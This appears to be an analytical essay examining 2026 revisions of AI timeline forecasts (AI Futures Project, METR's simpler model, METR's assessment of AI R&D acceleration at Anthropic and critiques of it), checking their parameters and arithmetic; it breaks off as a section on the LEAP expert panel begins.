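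He also listed what would change his mind. He expected the growth of time horizons to slow in the next year or two, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, as fast as they had since 2024. He would move to earlier dates if the trend continued at its current pace, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He most wanted data on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Because he wrote this down before the evidence came in, the next two revisions are easier to judge.

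### A simpler model from METR

Kwa then built a reduced version of the model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. Kwa objected especially to the parameter that sets how fast doubling times shrink, because changing it could move the AC's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049.

His model tracks f, the fraction of AI research that AI can do, instead of time horizons. If AI does its share almost instantly and people do the rest, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when f is 50% and 100 when f is 99%. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and that it would follow an S-shaped curve as effective compute grew. In the median simulation, f reached 99% in 2032.

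Kwa left out shrinking doublings, superhuman research taste and complete automation, all of which would bring dates forward, and still got a date in the early 2030s. The forecast therefore doesn't depend entirely on the most disputed part of the larger model. But he spent about 15 hours on the work and took his inputs from other timeline models and from asking around, so his result is a much better check on the equations than on the inputs.

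### New data and a strong impression in April 2026

The slowdown that Kokotajlo expected had not appeared by April. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and newly tested AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time he used from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

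Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that an AC would need, from three years to one year. The only explanation in the update is "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

A toy calculation helps separate the two changes. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and each doubling takes the same time. A horizon of three working years (6,000 hours) is then 12.6 doublings away, and a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) is 11.0 doublings away.

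| Horizon an AC needs | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 year | 60 months | 44 months |

Together the changes shorten the forecast by 25 months. The lower threshold accounts for six to nine of those months, or roughly a quarter to a third, depending on which change one makes first. In the real model each doubling takes less time than the last, so both changes have smaller effects, and Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half.

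Lifland's forecast provides a rough comparison, because the update mentions no change to his threshold and his median moved at least as far. The new doubling time alone was enough to move it that much. About 18 doublings separate one hour from his threshold, so shortening each by a month makes the forecast date a year and a half earlier.

The doubling time was partly a judgement too. Kokotajlo had noted in December that horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, but he had expected this to be temporary. The new data gave him a reason to think the fast trend would last longer, and he had said in advance that such data would change his view.

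He gave no such warning about the threshold, and the case for cutting it is weaker. An impressive AI can be a reason to lower the threshold if it is more useful than one would expect from its measured horizon, because a shorter horizon would then be enough to replace engineers. The update does mention that coding agents had suddenly become much more popular. But Opus 4.6 had already moved the forecast through its measured horizon, so if Kokotajlo was impressed by the same ability that METR measured, he counted it twice. The update doesn't compare what Opus 4.6 and earlier models could do at the same measured horizon, which would help to settle this. Still, his uncertainty about the threshold was far larger than the cut. In December he had wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether an AC would need one of 100 years.

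### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

By August the forecasters had decided that the time horizon was too unreliable to be the forecast's only basis. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. They kept the method but added two others based on coding uplift and revenue, the quantities Kokotajlo had asked for in December. Brendan Halstead, who had worked on the model, also published his own forecast for the first time.

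Each method estimates the effective compute at which the AC arrives, and the rest of the model converts this into a date. The revenue method relates the yearly revenue of the leading AI company to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index now rises 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they think a company would have when it first built an AC.

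Both that figure and the growth rate are guesses. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the forecasters expected this to slow and used median estimates of fivefold to sevenfold. At sixfold growth, revenue takes about 15 months to increase tenfold, so two people whose estimates of the revenue of a company with an AC differ by a factor of ten will differ by that long about the date. Readers who commented on the update at the AI Futures Project trusted this method least. They pointed out that a company can sell more without its AI becoming more capable, and that competition can hold revenue down while capability rises. The forecasters had made similar points, and they gave uplift the most weight.

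### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to engineers' speed, so the part of the uplift above 1 is what AI contributes. The simple version of the method assumes that this part grows exponentially. If U is the uplift now, U* the uplift at which the AC arrives and d the doubling time, then

waiting time = d × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are U = 2, U* = 20 and d = 5 months. The part of U above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, this takes 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

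The starting uplift of 2 is a compromise between sources that disagree widely. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, the average answer was 4. Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, and Kokotajlo assumed the figure for coding alone would be higher. In July, METR (2026) published another estimate, of about 2.8 for Anthropic's researchers under its assumptions.

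The estimate of the doubling time started from two surveys of Anthropic employees, taken seven months apart. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4, so the part above 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, at about two months each. The second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose opinions he respects, had a subjective sense that uplift was growing more slowly.

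He argued that exaggeration by employees wouldn't distort the trend unless it had been getting worse. This is true if they always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor. But the surveys also differed in other ways. The figure of 1.25 is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while 4 is a geometric mean from the later survey. A small error in the first figure changes the doubling time a lot, because the figure is only 0.25 above 1. If the true uplift was 1.5, the doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of the original two.

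The full model gives a median of 32 for the threshold. The forecasters lowered this to 20 because the model doesn't account for people using AI on coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than they do.

Changing one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Change | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
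| Uplift is now 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| The AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo added six months in deference to his colleagues. This may well have been wise, since Lifland and Greenblatt had thought hard about the question and the surveys were poor evidence. But a reader who looks only at his final adjustment to the model's output won't see that he deferred to them.

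The table also supports the decision to prefer uplift to time horizons. Kokotajlo's sources for the present uplift disagree widely, but using 1.2 instead of 4 changes the dates by only 20 months. The disputed parameter in the time-horizon method could move the AC date by two decades.

In the full model, uplift grows faster as the AC approaches, because AI speeds up its own development and the share of coding it can do rises to 100%. Kokotajlo's median from the full uplift method was October 2027, seven months earlier than in the simple version, according to figures a reader quoted from the website. He gave that method just under half the weight in his forecast.

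A high uplift might not be enough for an AC. Suppose AI does 95% of coding work almost instantly and people do the remaining 5%. Uplift is then 1/0.05 = 20, but a company that lost its engineers would finish nothing. One reader raised this objection, and the reply was that AI is taking over the work continuously, so uplift shows how close it is to doing everything. This holds only if no part of the work remains hard to automate at the end. The model rules out such a part by using a curve for the share of coding that is automated with a ceiling of 105%, so the share reaches 100% instead of levelling off below it. It is hard to see why some part of coding should stay beyond AI forever, but it could take years longer than the rest. Kwa called the 105% "somewhat arbitrary", and his own model approaches complete automation without reaching it.

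### Comparing progress with *AI 2027*

The forecasters also had their own scenario, *AI 2027*, as evidence. It contains many predictions with numbers and dates, so they could compare its pace with that of real events. In February, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, the AI Futures Project put it at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged.

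The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the August assessment dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. The prediction of how much AI would speed up research also scored badly. Lifland's team wrote the scenario before METR published its finding that AI tools slowed some developers down, and the AI Futures Project later concluded that it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year, so some of the apparent slowness comes from correcting the starting point.

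Other parts of the scenario are harder to quantify. The forecasters thought its account of coding automation in early 2026 was very accurate. But in the scenario, China had also merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority by mid-2026, and the forecasters saw no sign of this.

They turned the pace into a date by stretching the scenario's schedule. In the scenario, an AC arrives at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of that pace it takes 1.75/0.75 = 2.33 years, which gives mid-2027. At 60% it takes 2.9 years, which gives early 2028. This assumes that the ratio will stay the same as AI accelerates its own development. That phase has hardly begun, so events could keep up with the scenario in its first year and still fall far behind in its second.

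### From the model to three forecasts

The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they make no allowance for governments or companies deciding to slow down. The forecasters admitted that they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had assumed the opposite of what their documents implied. Anyone who wants to know when an AC will actually arrive has to add the chance of a slowdown. These are their final dates for the AC:

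| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo changed the model's output least. He moved the median one month earlier because the comparison with *AI 2027* pointed to mid-2027, and he narrowed the distribution slightly because the three methods agreed. He could think of no other argument that would move him much. The model's median must have been about December 2027, so a one-month shift is equivalent to giving the comparison about a fifth of the weight.

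Lifland again moved the AC date later to account for data bottlenecks and unknown errors, and again shortened the period after it to account for the automation of chip-making and the wider economy.

Halstead's inputs gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. This felt too confident to him, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which is a larger change in the odds at the later date. Some of his reasons favoured earlier dates. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers, and he expected more spending on computing power than the model assumed. But he thought progress might slow if AI's judgement and trustworthiness improved less quickly than its technical skill, and he expected unknown factors to cause delay. He didn't say how many percentage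 points each reason was worth, so a reader who rejects one can't work out how the forecast would change.

He adjusted the time from the AC to TED-AI more explicitly. The model doesn't include AI speeding up chip-making, so in each simulation he capped this period at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. To allow for unexpected delays, he also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. These numbers rest on judgement as much as his 60% and 80% do, but readers can see which missing factor each rule represents and replace that rule with their own.

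Some readers found it odd that colleagues who work in the same office and use the same model still make forecasts more than two years apart. One wrote that if Kokotajlo and Lifland couldn't persuade each other, he saw little reason to change his view. Another replied that the disagreement was itself informative. It does at least show how much their shared evidence leaves uncertain, which a combined forecast would have hidden.

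### What the agreement among methods is worth

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates, and the team calculated the results afterwards. This makes the agreement more impressive than if he had adjusted the inputs until the dates matched. The forecasters acknowledged that they might still have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views. They also said that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

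Each method needs a growth rate and a threshold, and Kokotajlo chose both in all three. Someone who already expects an AC in about two years will tend to find a threshold of 20 more natural than 200, even without working out the date each one implies. The methods also share the rest of the model, so if effective compute grows more slowly than the forecasters assume, all three dates will be too early. Their evidence overlaps too, since the uplift surveys and much of the revenue data come from Anthropic.

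Statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If n estimates each have a typical error of σ, and r is the correlation between their errors, then their average has a typical error of

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n)

If three methods each have a typical error of two years and their errors are independent (r = 0), their average has a typical error of 1.15 years. If r is 0.8, the average has a typical error of 1.86 years, so adding the second and third methods barely reduces the error. Nobody has measured r here, but it is probably much closer to 0.8 than to 0, because the same person chooses the inputs and the same model processes them.

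The agreement protects the forecast against a fault in one method, but not against a mistake in Kokotajlo's general sense of how close the AC is. If time horizons turn out to mean little for real work, the other two methods still give about the same date, which answers part of Kwa's complaint about the December version.

Halstead's results suggest that such a mistake could matter. He used the same model, and before any adjustment his inputs gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030. Kokotajlo's forecast, which is almost unchanged from the model's output with his own inputs, reaches 90% in April 2030. It would be a better test of the methods if people with very different expectations chose the inputs, preferably with each person using one method and not seeing the others' results. If their dates still agreed, Kokotajlo would have a much stronger reason to narrow his distribution.

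## METR's 2026 estimate of AI acceleration at Anthropic, and how forecasters used it

The August forecasts relied on surveys of Anthropic's staff, since outsiders had little better evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR studied the question from inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027 and named METR's report as the most important reason.

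Outsiders can check part of METR's first figure, which is largely a measurement. The 80% is a judgement based on evidence that Anthropic has not let METR publish.

### Access and redactions

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the project. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

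Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

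METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### The measured speed-up

Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, starting from March 2024. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A reader's post, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), gives the later rate as 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

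The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficult the benchmarks' tasks are. That assumption determines the scale, and a straight line on one scale can bend upwards on another. Brinsa reports that changing the assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

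Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The public models alone could fit that explanation. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. That is still a large acceleration, but some of the 1.9 would then be a one-time gain.

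Most of the METR team settled on "about twice" and said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. All these figures concern well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks contain.

### How METR reached 80%

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, so it couldn't explain the acceleration. Factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but by October 2026 METR thought AI was responsible for most of the extra speed, "perhaps" 80%. This was a subjective estimate, and METR published no calculation for it.

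*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the reasons for the estimate are redacted. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The public evidence is fairly thin. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work, and the average answer in October was 12 times. METR called the polls very loose evidence. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

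The blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in a November comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores had also started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores didn't show a similar change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from this kind of training a year later.

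This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and would help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when all developers are counted. But it makes the second half of METR's judgement harder to accept on public evidence. OpenAI's faster trend continued at a steady rate after the change, so a year of Anthropic's faster trend doesn't show that AI is now sustaining it. Outsiders can't tell whether METR has seen data that settle the question.

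### From 80% to a speed-up of 1.7

The AI Futures Project needed the part of the acceleration that AI had caused, because in its model that part feeds on itself. If progress is m times as fast as before and AI caused a share s of the increase, then

AI-driven speed-up = 1 + s × (m − 1)

With m = 1.9 and s = 0.8 this is 1.72. Dividing the increase by multiplication instead gives 1.9^0.8 = 1.67. In their update of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the figure at 1.7. It is sensitive to both inputs:

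| Measured speed-up | AI caused 50% of the increase | AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 1.90 | 2.44 |

A speed-up of 1.7 was far more than the forecasters had expected. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. That speed-up also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the forecasters had judged overall progress to be slower than in the scenario.

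Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised; according to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, and thought that anyone who was had made a mistake earlier. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 alongside a new model.

### Keeping only the runs that match

To account for METR's report, the forecasters kept only the AI Futures Model simulations in which AI's speed-up matched METR's figure, and looked at when the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrived in them. They did not change the model or its inputs.

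This is a crude way to apply Bayes' rule, because it discards every run that doesn't match the evidence and keeps the rest at full weight. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's inputs would have had a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

The surviving runs had a median SAR date of February 2027. The date moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This limited the rise to 1.2 to 1.7 over six months, and most of the runs that reached 1.7 had risen even faster than that.

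Suppose the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 grows exponentially. In one run, the speed-up rises from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, so the excess grows from 0.2 to 0.7 and doubles every 3.3 months. In another, the speed-up rises from 1.05 to 1.7 over the same period, so the excess doubles every 1.6 months. Both runs match METR's figure in November, but the first needs another 12 months to reach a tenfold speed-up and the second needs six. A single measurement of the level does little to narrow down the growth rate, so the growth rate after filtering depends on which runs happen to match that measurement.

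### Simpler extrapolations and the new forecasts

Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how many research tasks AI has automated | late 2027 |
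| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, in which better AI software speeds up its own improvement | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered for 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The first method assumes only that the recent pace will continue, not that AI will speed up research any further, so it depends much more on the measured 1.9 than on the 80%. The second method relies on staff's own reports. The forecasters warned that these might be too optimistic, but they also thought an exponential curve might be too cautious.

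All the forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The forecasters gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The forecasters said they had published quickly because of the urgency and might have made modelling errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

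As in August, the agreement between the methods is only weak evidence that they are right, because they rely on much of the same evidence. Most of them start from METR's report or Anthropic's own data.

### How much faster researchers would have to be

The day after METR's report, Cotra explained step by step why, if AI makes overall progress nearly twice as fast, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that.

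Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half of this progress, doubling its pace without extra training compute requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If they normally supply two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. Improving algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If both inputs matter equally, making researchers k times faster makes algorithms improve only √k times as fast, so researchers must be 4 to 9 times faster. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, she arrived at about 10, which she noted was surprisingly close to the 12 in the Slack polls.

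This quantity is called serial labour acceleration. A value of 10 means that AI is as useful to researchers as having ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. Greenblatt discussed the idea earlier in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, where he thought even a value of 4 was very unlikely.

Karthik Tadepalli at first accepted a similar calculation. In an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, he wrote that a value of 7 was enough to produce an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.6. On 22 November he explained why he had changed his mind in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026).

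He asked what Anthropic would give up to keep its AI. In Greenblatt's model, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Extra staff help less than extra speed, because people get in each other's way. Tadepalli's figures imply that n times as many researchers are worth only about √n times the speed. The value of AI can then be restated as the share of researchers, or of experimental compute, that a company would sooner lose than its AI:

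| Serial labour acceleration | Researchers | Experimental compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 27% |
| 2.8 | 87% | 72% |
| 7 | 98% | 91% |
| 12 | 99% | 95% |

Tadepalli calculated the figures for 7, and the other rows follow from the same rules. He suspected that Anthropic's researchers would reject the trade. A company that would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI would already be very close to SAR, but METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

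OpenAI had asked its own staff this kind of question. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply an acceleration by a factor of about 1.3. In Greenblatt's model, that speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%, about an eighth of the increase METR measured. Tadepalli expected the true effect to be only a little larger.

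This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because OpenAI's survey measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful. If GPT-5.2 alone made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, the total speedup would be about 2. The survey also concerned a different company, and respondents may dislike losing colleagues for reasons unrelated to output. Even so, these differences can't easily explain the gap between 2 and 7.

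Other evidence also points to a figure well below 7. In July Thomas Kwa of METR had based his estimate of about 2.8 on how much code Anthropic's staff produced. They were merging eight times as much as before, and if coding had taken half their time, they would be √8 = 2.8 times as productive under a standard economic model. For the same formula to give 7, they would have to merge 49 times as much code. METR published this as Kwa's opinion, some colleagues disagreed with it, and the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. But code output had risen from 2.5 to 8 times its old level in two quarters, so reaching 49 times by October would have required a much steeper rise.

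Self-reports are weak support for the higher figure. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people thought AI made them three times as fast, but that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. That month METR (2026) told Anthropic that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Tadepalli added that people who happily report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they were 1,100% more productive. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours instead of a week, but wouldn't claim to be five times as fast at everything.

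If the true figure is nearer 3 than 10, running Cotra's calculation backwards implies that AI can't have caused most of a twofold acceleration. The match with the Slack polls is therefore weak confirmation.

### Experimental compute as a rival cause

Something else must then explain part of the acceleration, and Tadepalli suggests computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. Cotra's calculation and Tadepalli's earlier one had both assumed that experiment compute stayed on trend.

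In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute makes software progress 2^0.45 = 1.37 times as fast and overall progress 1.24 times as fast. That would explain about a quarter of the measured increase. Tadepalli thinks it very likely that Anthropic increased its experimental compute above trend, because researchers who produce more ideas need more compute to test them, and he writes that it would be "crazy" not to give it to them.

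Six days later, Tadepalli (2026) took this further in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half if a company increases experimental compute in proportion to the speed-up from AI. Given the exponents, when labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the software speed-up on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. AI's share is then roughly 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

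One could reasonably credit AI for the extra compute as well, because Anthropic bought it only after AI had made its researchers more productive. Forecasters still need to separate the two causes, because AI that improves AI research can keep improving itself, while extra compute has to be bought, installed and taken away from other uses. A fast trend that depends on both could slow down when the company runs out of chips to reassign.

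Outsiders can't tell from public data how large this effect was. METR saw Anthropic's training compute in each area and may have seen figures for experiments too. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. The check had a different purpose, but outsiders might have learned something from it about where the compute went.

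Tadepalli's remaining evidence about AI's share came from Google DeepMind. DeepMind's latest Gemini models had caught up on public benchmarks, although its reported automation of research looked closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. If AI assistance now decided who was ahead, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. This is a fair point, but it rests on released models, and he admits that DeepMind is probably still behind on internal ones.

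### From a superhuman researcher to expertise in everything

Even if METR is right about both numbers and SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI would still need expertise in many fields that have little to do with AI research. In the AI Futures Model, TED-AI is a later milestone on the same path as SAR, so evidence for an earlier SAR also moves the model's forecast for TED-AI earlier.

People who expect TED-AI much later usually dispute this step. They think AI will need data from other fields, which a superhuman AI researcher can't produce through AI research alone. Tadepalli finds this plausible but isn't sure. He mainly argues that METR's report has no bearing on it, because METR studied only AI research, and mostly the well-specified part. Someone who already expected AI to automate its own development and then stall in other fields therefore has no reason to change that view.

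He is right about the evidence, and it affects the 35–65% forecast more than the SAR forecast. A forecaster who gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 is assuming that, if SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI has about a 70% chance of following within the same year. The forecaster has to get that second 70% from the model or from judgement.

Other people who had read METR's report gave quite different probabilities for TED-AI or something close to it. On a podcast described in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave a probability of about 20% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leads to AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. In *Cold Takes*, Valentine (2026) put the probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 at around 20% and cited an estimate of 30% from the researcher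 Paul Christiano.

### What a reader can check

A reader can recalculate the 1.7, redraw the published scores, and see how much the result changes with different inputs. Nobody can do this for the 80%, because outsiders know only that METR gave that figure after seeing the evidence.

That is still evidence. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed. They also had sole control of their conclusions. But the team was not unanimous, and by METR's own account, much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who saw all of it might well arrive at 50%.

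Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how far such testimony should move a forecast. Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a 4% probability to a speed-up of at least 1.7, or odds of 1 to 24. If METR was ten times more likely to report what it did if the speed-up really was that large than if it was smaller, the odds become 10 to 24, or 29%. If it was 50 times more likely, the probability is 68%. Filtering the runs treats the probability as 100%. The filtered date of February 2027 is therefore what the model predicts if METR is right, and a forecaster who isn't certain of that should give some weight to the runs that the filter removed.

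Cotra, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project all moved towards or reaffirmed early dates after reading the same public report, so they add their own reasoning but no new observations of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) repeats the statement that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but it also adds no new observations, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

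An earlier case shows that redaction can change what readers believe. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version of the document Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR worked out 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was probably true, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the figure was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

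METR could make its judgement more useful without revealing secrets. It could give a range for the 80%, estimate the probability that the share is below 50%, and state how far its estimate moved after it saw the withheld evidence. Readers would still have to trust METR, but they would know how sure it was and how much of the estimate came from evidence they can't see.

### Re-weighting the runs or rebuilding the model

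When something happens that was very unlikely under a model, the forecaster may have been unlucky with the inputs, or the model may be wrong. Filtering deals only with the first possibility, because the forecaster looks for the combinations of inputs that could have produced the surprise and assumes that one of them is true.

Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 30% chance that the model misrepresents how AI speeds up research. She thinks a speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong. After seeing the speed-up, she should think the model is wrong with probability

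(0.3 × 0.20) / (0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.04) = 68%

She then uses the filtered runs to predict what will happen in the other 32% of cases. These numbers are invented, but the forecasters had long suspected that their model contained errors they hadn't found, and a result that the model gave only a 4% chance should have strengthened that suspicion.

The surviving runs can also be tested against evidence of AI's research taste. In the median run, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is partly why the filtered date is so early. The evidence is mixed. Halstead had cited tests in August that suggested expert-level taste on questions with checkable answers. On 20 November METR released new results on public models. Newsroom America reports that the models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither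 task is the same as choosing experiments, and Anthropic's internal models may be better. But if AI's taste turns out to be well below that of a median researcher, the surviving runs matched METR's number for the wrong reason, and their dates for SAR deserve little trust.

Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong by trying different inputs and changes to the model's structure. They called this work highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Many different changes could make the model produce 1.7 in November 2026, so if they had immediately rebuilt it to do so, the match with METR's figure would no longer have been a sign that the model works.

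The forecasters had only a few days to respond, so filtering the runs was a sensible first step, and the simpler extrapolations gave some protection against a fault in the model. Requiring a 1.2 speed-up in May was also useful, because it tested the runs against a second point in time. More such requirements would help, especially on research taste and experimental compute, where Anthropic's data could contradict the runs. If almost no runs met all the requirements, that would be a good reason to rebuild the model.

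## The LEAP panel, and how experts, superforecasters and models have scored

The forecasts that moved to 2027 in November 2026 came from a handful of colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks several hundred people and keeps their answers to score them. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and will answer a new set of questions about once a month until 2028.

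### Who sits on the panel

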